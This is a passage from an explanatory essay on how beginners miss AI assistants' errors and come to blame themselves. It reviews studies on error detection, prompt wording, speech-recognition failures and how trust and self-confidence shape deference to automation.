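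The code came from Code Llama, one of the strongest public models for programming in mid-2024. Current models make far fewer mistakes, but their code may be no easier for beginners to read. Zi and colleagues judged that the features that puzzled students were usually part of the concise Python that experienced programmers normally write.

### Obvious errors and plausible ones

Errors in explanations, like errors in code, can be easy or hard to see. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined the feedback that GPT-4 gave 70 students on a mock statistics exam in Munich. Most students on the course were in their first term. Although the model had the instructors' correct answers to work from, 167 of its 2,389 pieces of feedback (7%) contained an error, an average of more than two per student. The errors mostly affected students who needed help,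 since about 11% of the feedback on wrong answers was faulty, compared with 3% on right answers.

Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students could easily identify from convincing but wrong explanations. One exam question asked students to interpret a figure of 0.3021 for the link between household income and holiday spending. Ten students correctly answered that people spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income. The feedback described this as wrong and gave the answer as 30 cents. Most students should see that the two amounts are practically the same. Students should also easily notice the error in feedback that mentioned birds and fish when the question was about dogs and cats.

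Another question used a variable that recorded only whether a household had any children (1 for yes, 0 for no). In 30 cases, the feedback treated it as the number of children. This changes the result's meaning from a difference between households with and without children to the effect of each additional child. Both readings sound reasonable, and a student in a first statistics course has little reason to suspect the wrong one.

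The researchers expect errors like this to do more lasting harm because they "silently" introduce wrong ideas, but they did not test which errors the students noticed. They also point out that even an obvious error can mislead a student who is unsure of the answer. A student who correctly wrote 0.3021 euros and saw it marked wrong might decide that they had misunderstood the question, and so blame themselves for the AI's error.

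Students describe a similar divide. According to *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), they can easily check whether a reference exists, but they need to know the subject to detect flawed reasoning, which tends to go unnoticed. Computer engineering students mostly caught errors in coding and technical topics, possibly because they know those topics best, though they probably also ask about them most.

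In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems. Three groups got AI-written feedback that contained errors every time, half of the time or never, and a fourth group got no feedback. Learners whose feedback always contained errors improved more than those who got no feedback, but they were also more confused and spent longer on the problems. The researchers suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result.

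The group whose feedback was wrong half of the time did not improve significantly. Constant errors may be easier to notice than occasional ones mixed in with correct answers. The experiment did not test this explanation, but if it is right, beginners should have more trouble catching errors when an assistant is usually correct.

### When people know there is something to find

As with faulty texts, people seem to catch more errors when finding them is the whole task. Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, gave 639 Chinese undergraduates an AI-generated report of about 1,200 words with 12 planted errors: four invented or misrepresented citations, four logical fallacies, and four conclusions that the evidence didn't support. Students had to mark each error and explain what was wrong, and on average they caught 53.9%.

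This is far above the 15% in Li and colleagues' study, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Fan and Chang's students were in their third year, and their only task was to find errors. Fan and Chang had also adjusted the difficulty in advance, aiming for errors that between 20% and 80% of students would catch, so a result near the middle partly reflects the design. Even so, the students missed almost half of the errors.

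Practice revising AI drafts helped a little. Before the test, the students had written four reports under different arrangements. Those who had evaluated and revised complete AI drafts caught 61.2% of the errors, while the other groups caught between 51% and 53%. Students' satisfaction with their own work was almost unrelated to how many errors they caught (r = 0.015).

Even experts miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system of three AI agents that rates teaching videos, and an experiment in which experts said how much they agreed with its ratings. The experts rejected 44% of the ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. But rating a lesson is partly subjective, so an expert could reasonably accept a rating that was slightly off.

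### Which beginners miss more

In Li and colleagues' study, people with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. When the chatbot made errors, practice scores fell more for women and for people who knew less about statistics. Stevens News does not report the size of these differences.

People can resist an error's effects without reporting it. Someone who knows some statistics might solve a problem in their own way and never notice that the chatbot's method was wrong, which could explain why prior knowledge protected people's scores. The difference between women and men has no such obvious explanation, though women may have consulted the chatbot more often or followed it more closely. Zi and colleagues found no significant difference by gender, but with 32 students they could have missed one.

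Zi and colleagues' results suggest that the difficulty may lie in the language of the descriptions. Students raised without English predicted 68% of the outputs correctly from the descriptions, compared with 82% to 88% for students raised with English. There was no clear difference on the code itself. Li's participants may similarly have found long explanations in a second language harder to check, even if the statistics was no harder for them.

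The evidence on chatbot experience is mixed. In Li and colleagues' study, more experienced participants reported more errors. But Zi and colleagues found no clear link between using AI and understanding its code, and in Ren's study, more frequent users accepted more wrong advice. Experience may teach people that chatbots make mistakes, or it may just get them used to following the advice.

People may learn from experience with a chatbot only if they find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed five questions with a chatbot that argued for an answer. The questions, on subjects such as physics and probability, each had two possible answers, and students in a trial run got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. When people learned the correct answer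 after each conversation, a chatbot that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the chatbot that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%, so people were no better at resisting the wrong one. The treasurer got this kind of feedback from his bank statement, but people don't get it for most of what they ask an assistant.

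*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) cites a study by Prather and colleagues in which stronger novice programmers could ignore an AI's poor suggestions, while struggling ones followed them and went further off course. Research by Jussupow and colleagues, cited in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), found that wrong AI advice misled novices more easily than experienced radiologists, but that the experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Judging advice by whether it matches one's own view is therefore only as reliable as that view.

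Habits matter as well as knowledge. Students in Fan and Chang's study who tended to hand their judgement over to AI caught fewer errors. The students' own ratings of how well they monitored their thinking did not predict how many errors they caught.

### Errors in everyday use

Experiments with planted errors measure how often people catch mistakes, but not how often an assistant makes them. Current systems can have very low error rates. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors checked every message that an AI tutor drafted. They found factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts, or about 0.1%. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. The tutors may have missed some errors, and school mathematics is easier for an AI model than many of the things people ask about.

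Beginners also report few AI errors in ordinary coursework. *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) analysed 962 exchanges with AI that 145 first-year software engineering students in Sydney recorded in journals. The students rated 82.2% of the outputs as perfect, 17.3% as having minor flaws and 0.5% as having major errors. Nobody independently checked the outputs, so these ratings could mean the AI was nearly always right or the students missed many of its mistakes. Students also had to write more if they recorded a flaw, which gave them a reason to choose "perfect".

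When students did step in, it was mostly because the output didn't suit their project (74.4% of 172 cases). Only 16.9% of the cases involved something incorrect. Students know what their project needs, so they can judge whether an answer fits it without knowing much about software. The treasurer's formula was also a poor fit, but he had to understand the formula to see that.

On a five-point scale, students were 0.43 points less confident in their assessment when they saw a minor flaw than when they rated an output perfect. A novice who suspects an error may therefore be unsure whether the suspicion is justified, and could easily dismiss it.

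### When the error returns as the learner's own

An error that a learner doesn't notice can later look like the learner's own mistake. Suppose someone accepts a chatbot's wrong explanation of the median on Monday and uses it in a test on Friday, and the teacher marks the answer wrong. The learner wrote the answer without help, so the obvious explanations are that they didn't study enough or are bad at statistics. They may not think of the chatbot as a possible cause, because they saw nothing wrong with its explanation on Monday.

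This is an inference from the research on detection. None of these studies tested how learners explain a later failure caused by a planted error. The closest result is Li and colleagues' finding that undetected errors lowered both learning and self-efficacy, which is learners' belief that they could do the task. People who knew that a chatbot had misled them would have less reason to doubt themselves. But getting most of the problems wrong could lower anyone's confidence, whatever they thought the cause was.

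The inference also fits the small self-serving bias among Ren's students, because they had just read ChatGPT's advice and had to rate how much it contributed. The learner in the Friday test has no such reminder. If this difference matters, people are likely to blame an assistant less when more time passes between the advice and the failure, and more when someone reminds them where their method came from.

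Blaming oneself would often be reasonable, too. If an assistant makes one mistake in a thousand answers and a beginner misunderstands one in twenty, most of the beginner's failures are misunderstandings. A beginner who has learned this from experience will look for the fault in themselves first and will usually be right, but this habit would mislead them in the rare case when the assistant was at fault.

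Not everyone in this position would blame themselves. The learner might blame the teacher for marking a correct answer wrong, much as one of Zi's students blamed the sample output. They might also reread the conversation and find the bad explanation. The treasurer would find this harder if he had never seen the bank statement. A year later, when another member found the accounts wrong, the treasurer might not remember that an assistant had written the formula in his own spreadsheet.

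## How users infer the cause of a failure

How strongly beginners should suspect themselves after a failure can be calculated from how often they and the assistant each make errors.

### When self-blame is a good bet

Suppose the user makes an error in a proportion u of tasks and the AI in a proportion a. Suppose also that the two kinds of error are independent, so that one makes the other no more or less likely, and that either is enough to make the task fail. The task then succeeds only if both get it right, which has probability (1 − u)(1 − a). It fails the rest of the time, and those failures include every task on which the user erred. So:

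P(user erred, given failure) = u / (1 − (1 − u)(1 − a))

The formula for the AI is the same, with a in the numerator instead of u. If a beginner errs in 30% of tasks and an assistant errs in 5%, 3,350 out of 10,000 tasks fail. The beginner erred in 3,000 of those failures (90%) and the assistant in 500 (15%). The percentages add up to more than 100 because both erred in 150 tasks.

| User | User's error rate (u) | AI's error rate (a) | Failures in 10,000 tasks | User erred in | AI erred in |
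|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3,350 | 90% | 15% |
| Expert | 0.05 | 0.05 | 975 | 51% | 51% |
| Beginner with a worse assistant | 0.30 | 0.15 | 4,050 | 74% | 37% |

These rates are invented for illustration. Real ones vary from task to task, and few people know their own.

The beginner and the expert in the first two rows use the same assistant, but the expert should suspect it more than three times as strongly as the beginner should. This suggests another way to interpret the memory stick experiment. Students who knew more about computers were more likely to blame the equipment, and they could have reasoned that they seldom made such mistakes. The women who had just read the invented claim that women did worse on the task had a reason to think their own error rate was high.

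### Overrating the assistant

The treasurer has to guess both his own error rate and the assistant's. Suppose he correctly estimates that he errs in 30% of tasks but believes the assistant errs in only 1%. He will then expect the assistant to have erred in 3% of failures. If its real error rate is 15%, it erred in 37% of them. He should still check his own work first, since he erred in 74%, but he is wrong to almost rule out the assistant.

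Underestimating the assistant's error rate can also lead the user to misjudge his own. He expects about 31% of tasks to fail, and about 41% do. He could conclude from the extra failures that the assistant is worse than he thought. But if he is sure that it makes errors in only 1% of tasks, he can explain the extra failures only by his own errors. To account for them all, he would have to make errors in about 40% of tasks, so he would overestimate his own error rate by a third.

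A user who finds a mistake of his own is less likely to look for another. His mistake explains the failure, so the chance that the assistant also erred falls from 37% to its ordinary rate of 15%. If he stops looking, he will miss a second error about one time in seven. The treasurer may stop looking for other faults in the formula once he realises that he never mentioned the length of his list.

If the treasurer could rule out any error of his own, he would know that the assistant was at fault, however reliable he thought it was. An accountant could do this by checking the request and the data, but the treasurer doesn't know what a correct request would contain. He has to rely on his general impressions of how often he and the assistant make mistakes.

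### When a vague request causes the error

The calculation assumes that the user's errors are independent of the assistant's, but with chatbots they often aren't. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on the skills people need to develop software with AI, reviews research on this and reports that people routinely leave things out when they describe tasks, and that the quality of the output depends more on how well people express themselves than on how hard the task is. If so, a poor request makes an AI error more likely.

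Suppose 30% of requests are vague, and the assistant guesses wrong on half of these and on 5% of clear requests. Out of 10,000 tasks, the vague requests lead to 1,500 failures and the clear ones to 350. In 81% of the failures, then, "I asked badly" and "the assistant got it wrong" are both true. More exact rates would not settle whether the user or the assistant is to blame, because that depends on who should have supplied the missing detail.

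This version fits the treasurer better than the first, because his request left the assistant to guess the number of rows.

Errors can be linked in other ways. A confident answer may persuade the user to skip a check, so that the assistant's error leads to the user's. A hard task may also cause both to make mistakes. Users who find their own mistake on such a task have less reason to rule out an error by the assistant than the simple calculation suggests.

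### Inferring causes from outcomes

People take hidden causes into account when they learn from results. Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes*, argued that this is rational, because a bad result is weaker evidence of a bad choice when something hidden sometimes spoils results. The researchers tested this in two experiments, with 80 and 255 people. According to Psychological Science, participants recruited online imagined mining for gold. They chose repeatedly between a yellow mine and a green one, and each choice gave them gold or rocks.

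In one learning task, a hidden agent sometimes intervened. People learned more from good results when the agent caused only bad ones, and more from bad results when it caused only good ones. Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*, adapted the task for 90 people aged 7 to 25. They told participants about a robber who sometimes replaced the gold with rocks, a millionaire who sometimes put gold in both mines, and a sheriff who sometimes left gold or rocks at random. After each result, participants said whether they thought the agent had caused it. They often blamed the robber for rocks and rarely blamed the millionaire.

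In Cohen and colleagues' study, the millionaire never supplied rocks, so participants who found rocks in the millionaire's territory were right to take them as evidence against their own choice. A novice who thinks the assistant almost never errs treats it like the millionaire. The novice may reason as well as the participants did and still wrongly take the blame, because the assistant does supply wrong answers. The participants also had the advantage that the researchers had told them what each agent did.

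Naming the right cause did not always affect what people learned. Children aged 7 to 12 gave sensible answers about the agents, but their choices best fitted a model that learned from results alone. A child could apparently blame the robber for the rocks and still value the mine less. The choices of adolescents and adults fitted models that took the agents into account.

When people have to decide whether skill or luck caused a result, they tend to blame their failures on luck. *Blaming luck, claiming skill* (Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people had 800 milliseconds to hit a cartoon mole on a touchscreen. During some periods, they got a positive result only if they hit near the mole's centre, and during others the result was random. Participants had to say after each result whether it reflected skill or chance, without being told when the rule changed.

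The 66 participants were right 65% of the time on average. The 51 whom the researchers analysed further chose "skill" more often after a good result than after a bad one. A slight tendency to do this was justified, because good results were a little more common in the skill periods (56% against 50%). But participants were less accurate when a bad result was their own doing than when it was random, and they were overconfident when they blamed chance.

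Okamoto and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the answers to find out why. Participants behaved as though the target area around the mole's centre was almost twice as large as it was, so they thought many of their misses were good hits and blamed the bad results on chance. They also weighed good and bad results differently, but removing the inflated target from the model worsened its fit the most.

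These people underestimated u, their own error rate in the earlier calculation. A beginner who errs in 30% of tasks but believes the figure is 10% will suspect an assistant with a 5% error rate in 34% of failures, although it erred in only 15%. People who overrate themselves therefore blame the assistant too much, the opposite of what happens when they overrate the assistant.

The experiment counts against the idea that people generally blame themselves when the cause is unclear. But the task was to tap a cartoon mole, which most people probably expect to be able to do, whereas many beginners do not expect to be good at spreadsheets. The researchers also excluded 15 people, who had either done no better than guessing at telling skill from chance or given the same confidence rating throughout. Those in the first group may have been the most like the treasurer.

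Participants in these experiments got a result after every choice, but in many assisted tasks people make several decisions and see only one result at the end. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. Each of 26 players divided five aircraft between attack and defence over seven minutes, with one AI adviser for each, and saw a score at the end.

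Players tended to score higher if they sent out defenders late and gradually, but the defence adviser's usual strategy was to send them immediately and in a batch. The timing of attacks mattered less, yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late and left their defence as it was.

Parakh and Feigh conclude that players misjudged which adviser's suggestions needed correcting. They inferred this from the players' moves, but some players may have kept aircraft in reserve because losing made them more cautious. The experiment didn't measure whether players blamed themselves, but it does show how a single final score can leave people unsure which step to fix. The treasurer's £930 likewise depended on his list, his request and the formula.

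Parakh and Feigh also cite earlier research in which people tended to divide responsibility for good outcomes but blame bad ones on either the human or the AI alone. Looking for one culprit is sensible if errors are independent, since both parties erred in only 150 of the beginner's 3,350 failures, but it works badly when a vague request leads the assistant to guess wrong.

### The request as a suspect

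Users control the request, so it is an obvious place for them to look for the fault. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study in which 120 students tried to get working code from Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. The students came from three American universities and colleges and had completed one introductory course. Current models are far more capable, so the success rates are out of date, but the students' explanations are still useful.

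Each student had eight problems like those in their course. They saw a few inputs with the correct outputs and had to describe in words what the program should do. A cartoon cow called Charlie then showed them the code that Codex had written and whether it passed the tests. If it failed, they could edit the description or move on, but they could not edit the code.

Only 24% of attempts succeeded, although students eventually solved 57% of the problems. One student solved a problem on the 32nd attempt, and another gave up after 26.

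When the researchers asked students about difficulties, the most common theme was that Charlie did not understand them, which came up in 91 comments. Another 59 comments were about the generated code, and 41 were about the students' own struggles, such as not understanding the problem or the code. In 23 of the 91 comments, students said that Charlie had failed to understand a good description. One student who could not think of a better way to word a description said, "I had no idea where to go from there."

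These students seemed mostly to blame the machine, but their answers may overstate this. The researchers asked what problems they had run into "working with Charlie", which invited complaints about Charlie. They had also told the students that the experiment was not a test of their programming skills. And saying "Charlie doesn't understand me" doesn't necessarily mean blaming Charlie, since people also say this when they think they are explaining badly.

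The students' ratings suggest that failure lowered their opinion of both themselves and Charlie. Those with lower success rates felt more insecure, stressed or discouraged, and judged Charlie to be less competent and less reliable.

### When rewording gives misleading evidence

A user who suspects that the wording of a prompt caused a failure can test this by changing the wording and trying again. Nguyen and colleagues found two ways this test can mislead.

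Sometimes students edited a description and got exactly the same code back. This happened to 72 of the 120 students, in 104 submissions, and often led them to give up. Of the 340 problems that students abandoned, 70 were cases of this kind. The edit might not have fixed the real gap in the description, but a student could reasonably conclude that the wording made no difference and that the model was at fault.

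Codex's output was partly random. When students resubmitted the same description, it produced a substantially different program in 86 of 107 cases. One student asked, "If I'm not changing anything, why is that changing?"

Randomness can make a useless edit look like a successful one. Suppose a request has a one-in-five chance of producing working code, however it is worded. Someone who submits four versions has a 59% chance of getting working code at least once. If a reworded version works, they will naturally credit the last change and conclude that their earlier requests were badly worded.

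The students' ideas about how Codex worked may have encouraged this. Many thought that it looked for keywords, and some imagined it using them to fetch code from a kind of dictionary. People who believe this will try to find the right words. One student forgot to say that a function should return something, and the code improved after the description mentioned it. The student took this as a sign that "computerized words" gave more control, but the new description had also added a missing requirement.

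### Missing information or the wrong words

Students might fail because they lack the technical vocabulary or because they leave out information. These are different kinds of self-blame with different remedies. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested both explanations in *Substance Beats Style*, using 1,749 descriptions that 80 of the students had written.

To test how vocabulary affected the code, the researchers replaced technical terms with other words that students used, such as "whole number" for "integer", and left the rest of the description unchanged. They then had two newer models write code from both versions, 200 times each. Some poor substitutes made the code worse, such as calling a list a "set", which is a different type of data, or asking a program to "print" a result that it should return. But replacing students' non-standard terms with the correct ones did not reliably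 improve the code.

To test the role of information, experienced teachers listed the facts, or "clues", that a good description of each problem would contain. One program had to calculate a shopping bill. Six eggs at 0.99 each, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves at 3.50 each come to 14.43, or 15.4401 with 7% tax, so the correct output was 15.44. One student described every step except the rounding, and the code failed. When the student added that the result should have two decimal places, the code worked.

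Students' final descriptions succeeded 86% of the time when they contained all the clues and 40% of the time when any were missing. Some of the successes with missing clues occurred because students had written the expected answers into the description or because function names gave a clue away.

Students often made cosmetic changes to a description that needed another fact. Some got into a cycle, editing the text and returning to a failure they had already seen. Students eventually solved 30% of the problems where this happened, compared with 72% of the others. Information was missing in 90% of the edits made in these cycles, and three-quarters of the edits only reworded, expanded or trimmed the existing text. Most students who got out of a cycle did so by adding a clue or more detail.

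The evidence on vocabulary is stronger than the evidence on information. Lucchetti and colleagues tested the effect of changing words in the descriptions, but not of adding missing clues. Students who included every clue may have been better at the task in other ways. The teachers also chose the clues partly by looking at successful descriptions, which would make complete descriptions look more effective.

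Still, the results suggest that many students who thought they had written a good description had left something out. Those who blamed their vocabulary were right that the description was at fault, but the problem was missing information. If the treasurer had thought "I left something out" instead of "I worded it badly", he might have mentioned the 64 rows.

Sometimes the student had done nothing wrong. One description contained every clue and told the program to add up the masses of entries that were planets. The function's input was also called "planets", and the model's code checked whether each entry was in that input, which was always true. In another problem, three students asked for every other letter to be a capital, and the model's code also moved all the capitals to the front. A student who blamed the description for one of these failures would have been mistaken, but could have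 learned this only by reading the code.

### Novices who build software by prompting

Beginners make similar omissions with later models. Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, studied more than 900 students on an introductory programming course in Auckland in 2024. The students saw pictures of what a program should do, then tried to produce the program by conversing with GPT-4o mini, which could not see the pictures. Their most common mistakes were leaving out key details, such as the type of result the program should return. The researchers suggest that the students did not realise these details mattered and relied on the AI to work them out.

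When the code failed, students focused more on clarifying what they meant and reviewing the details of the problem than on following the code step by step or examining the tests. They could not edit the code, so changing the request was the only repair available, and their focus on it may not show that they were quick to suspect it. The researchers had also asked which strategies worked best for refining prompts, which presupposed that the prompt needed refining. Even so, the tests could have shown students which detail was missing, and students who don't look at them have to guess.

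Outside the classroom, many people now make software by "vibe coding", which means describing what they want and judging the result mainly by running it. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who do this, from professional developers to people who cannot program. The groups had broadly similar views of the code's quality, although their ability to evaluate it differed greatly. The paper concludes that vibe coding lets more people create software without giving them the expertise to judge it.

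People running a program can see that it has crashed but may not know why. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* describes users who revise their prompts blindly and lose track of which version worked. It also uses the term "Gulf of Envisioning" for non-experts' difficulty in foreseeing how a model will interpret their words. This difficulty arises before users act, whereas Norman's Gulf of Evaluation concerns what they can tell afterward. A novice facing both gulfs cannot tell whether a request was adequate, either when sending it or when seeing the result.

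Some people respond to a failure without looking for its cause. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an analysis of livestreamed sessions in which a non-professional pasted 31 error messages in a row into the chat. This person may have blamed the AI, themselves or nobody, since pasting an error message doesn't require an explanation for it. The same paper cites research in which experienced developers reviewed selected parts of the code and switched to editing it by hand when prompting stopped working. Their expertise let them test the assistant's work separately from their own request.

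### Speech recognition and feeling inadequate

Speech recognition can fail even when users have left nothing out. Studies have found that it makes more errors with some accents and dialects than with others. Koenecke and colleagues, for example, found that systems from five large American companies made more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers.

In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) asked 215 speakers of under-served dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast about these failures. The participants used voice technology regularly and spoke their own dialect fluently, so they were not novices in the usual sense. More than four-fifths expected the systems to understand them at least 75% of the time. When the systems didn't, 82.8% repeated themselves, and 49.8% said they sometimes gave up on the technology.

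Many participants knew that their speech was not the problem. They pointed out that the systems had not been designed with people like them in mind, and some traced the failures to the data behind the systems. Yet some of them still felt inadequate. One participant in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." A Navajo speaker in Tucson, who thought the technology was not made for their community, described always wondering "what am I doing wrong" and added that "it's really not your fault".

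The Tucson speaker also said that it never occurred to them at the time that the system might be at fault. So this may be partly a difference between what people think during a failure and what they conclude afterwards. Liang and Wassink interpret it more strongly, as people still blaming themselves even though they understand the real cause.

People who change how they speak to an assistant may feel more strongly that its errors are their fault. One Gulf Coast participant found that speaking more slowly and deliberately worked, though it felt like "compromising my natural way of speaking". Such a success shows that the person's speech affects the outcome, but not that anything was wrong with the speech. The treasurer could similarly conclude that the original request was at fault if a longer one happened to produce a better formula.

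The failures can also make people feel alone. Another Tucson participant asked, "why am I the only one struggling with this". Similarly, Norman's users kept quiet about their trouble with a device because everyone else seemed to manage. Liang and Wassink compare their findings with Bhattacharyya and Berdahl's research on women of colour who felt invisible at work. Ambiguous slights, such as being overlooked, tended to cause shame and self-blame, while clearer ones caused anger at the people responsible. A system's errors are usually ambiguous too, since it rarely makes clear why it misunderstood a command.

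The interviews do not show how common self-blame is. It came up in open-ended answers, and Liang and Wassink do not report how many people expressed it. The nearest figure is the 27.4% who said that voice technology made them self-conscious about their speech. The researchers also did not interview speakers of mainstream American English, who may also feel foolish when a device misunderstands them. Some experimental evidence does support a harmful effect. *Designing for Harm Reduction* (Wenzel and Kaufman, 2024) cites a controlled experiment by Wenzel and colleagues in which voice assistants' errors affected marginalised users' self-consciousness, self-esteem and mood.

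The probability calculation cannot account for these reactions. It estimates who probably made each error, so somebody must already have decided what counts as an error. A speech recogniser trained mostly on other dialects in effect treats a speaker's ordinary pronunciation as a mistake, and the speaker may come to see it that way too. The calculation also produces only a belief about the cause, and these speakers could hold the right belief and still feel inadequate. Similarly, a friend could show the treasurer the "50" and convince him that the formula was wrong, and he might still feel that he was no good with spreadsheets.

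## Self-confidence, trust and deference after a failure

The treasurer still has next year's accounts to do, even if he feels he is no good with spreadsheets. Whether he relies on the assistant again depends on how the failure changed his opinion of it and of himself. If he thinks less of himself but no less of the assistant, he has more reason to accept its next answer, even though its last one was wrong.

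### Trust relative to self-confidence

The idea of weighing these two opinions against each other comes from research on industrial automation. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments in which people operated a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could leave parts of the process to three automatic controllers or take over by hand, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee and Neville Moray reported in 1994 that people's use of automation was closely related to the difference between their trust in it and their self-confidence. People tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

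In one of the experiments, a statistical model based on trust and self-confidence accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used each controller. The model also included each person's general preference for manual or automatic control, so those percentages don't reflect trust and self-confidence alone. Another experiment, with different faults, gave similar results. Lee also found that operators checked the controllers they distrusted more often, which suggests that a user who still trusts an assistant after a failure will check it less.

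Lee's operators could always take over by hand, but novices often can't. The treasurer could add up the travel payments with a calculator, but he couldn't write the formula himself. If the only alternative is leaving a task undone, people may use an assistant they barely trust.

### How self-blame could increase deference

A calculation with invented numbers shows how an assistant's error could make someone defer to it more. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the treasurer's trust in the assistant (T) is 0.70 and his self-confidence (S) is 0.50, so T − S is 0.20. A failure then lowers T and S by a combined 0.20, split according to whom he blames.

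| Share of blame he puts on himself | Trust after the failure | Self-confidence after the failure | T − S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

If b is the share of the blame he puts on himself, T − S changes by 0.20 × (2b − 1). He therefore becomes more deferential whenever he takes more than half of the blame, even if the assistant caused the whole failure. After a second failure with the same division of blame, T − S would be 0.52 in the first row and −0.12 in the last, so in the last row he would now prefer to do the task himself. If the assistant is unreliable, the treasurer in the first row accepts more wrong answers, fails more often and loses more self-confidence.

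The calculation assumes that blame turns directly into lost confidence, but the loss depends on the kind of blame. On Weiner's account, novices who think "I am bad at this" should lose confidence for longer than those who think "I worded it badly". Someone who blames their wording may also lose confidence in their ability to use the assistant, and decide to do without it. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* describes trust as based on emotion as well as analysis, so a single embarrassing error could reduce trust in an assistant by more than the assistant's share of the blame would suggest.

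### The chess experiment

The main evidence for this loop comes from *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 100 people tried to find the best move in 30 chess puzzles, after three practice puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose a move, saw an AI system's suggestion, and then made a final move. They learned whether the final move was good, and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. For half of the participants, the AI's suggestions were right 80% of the time for the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time for the rest. The other half had the less accurate AI first.

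Chong and colleagues found that participants' self-confidence, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. They also concluded that people often "misattribute blame to themselves" and enter a "vicious cycle" of relying on a poor AI. They proposed that a poor AI leads to more bad moves, the negative feedback lowers people's self-confidence, and people then accept more of the AI's suggestions.

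This goes further than Lee and Moray's finding. If deference depends only on self-confidence, even the treasurer in the last row of the table defers slightly more despite his loss of trust, because his self-confidence falls from 0.50 to 0.48.

However, nobody seems to have asked the participants whom they blamed. Chong, Zhang and colleagues' published dataset, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*, lists moves, feedback and the two confidence ratings, but no question about blame. The researchers inferred misplaced blame from falling self-confidence, which has other possible causes. Someone who accepted a bad suggestion may have blamed the AI for the move but also lost confidence in their ability to spot bad advice. Others may have found the puzzles harder than they expected.

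The data could support a stricter test. Suppose a participant chose a good move, switched to the AI's bad one and was told the final move was wrong. Feedback covered only the final move, so this person might never learn that their first choice was right. If their self-confidence fell more than their confidence in the AI, that would be much better evidence of misplaced blame than a general decline.

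The evidence that poor advice lowered self-confidence is therefore stronger than the evidence that low self-confidence led people to accept more suggestions. The researchers controlled the AI's accuracy but not people's self-confidence, so those who accepted more suggestions may have differed in other ways. An AI that is wrong four times out of five is also far worse than current assistants at most tasks. When an assistant is usually right, a novice who defers to it will make few extra errors, although he may learn less and think worse of himself than he should.

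### Does the loop appear in other tasks?

*Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, from the same group at Carnegie Mellon University, reports a similar experiment in which 100 mechanical engineering students improved trusses, the triangular frameworks that hold up bridges and roofs. This time, students' confidence in the AI also affected whether they accepted its suggestions, as Lee and Moray would predict. The other difference was that the AI's accuracy did not affect students' self-confidence at first. When the accuracy later changed, self-confidence fell whether the AI had become worse or better.

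Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022), in *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, looked more closely at the first 20 problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, average self-confidence fell from 0.47 to 0.39 among students with the poor AI, and from 0.49 to 0.43 among those with the good AI. Most of the decline therefore seems to have come from the task's difficulty rather than the AI's mistakes. This is evidence against the first step of the loop, in which the AI's errors lower the user's self-confidence.

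The second step had more support. Among students with the poor AI, those with lower self-confidence generally relied on it more, but students' actual ability was almost unrelated to their reliance on it (a correlation of −0.04). Judging by their scores, about a third of the students' unaided moves were good. They would therefore have done better to ignore an AI that was right 20% of the time and follow one that was right 80% of the time, regardless of how good they thought they were.

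Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) found that people's self-confidence made no difference to how much they relied on an automatic system. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, 80 students sorted faulty products from sound ones with a system that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Wiczorek and Meyer designed the task so that the accuracy of students working alone would be between the two. Students who trusted the system more relied on it more. Many used the poorer system although they would have done better without it, and telling them after each decision whether they were right did not stop them. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that the students thought of the task as teamwork, in which they ought to use their partner's contribution, without having settled who was responsible for what.

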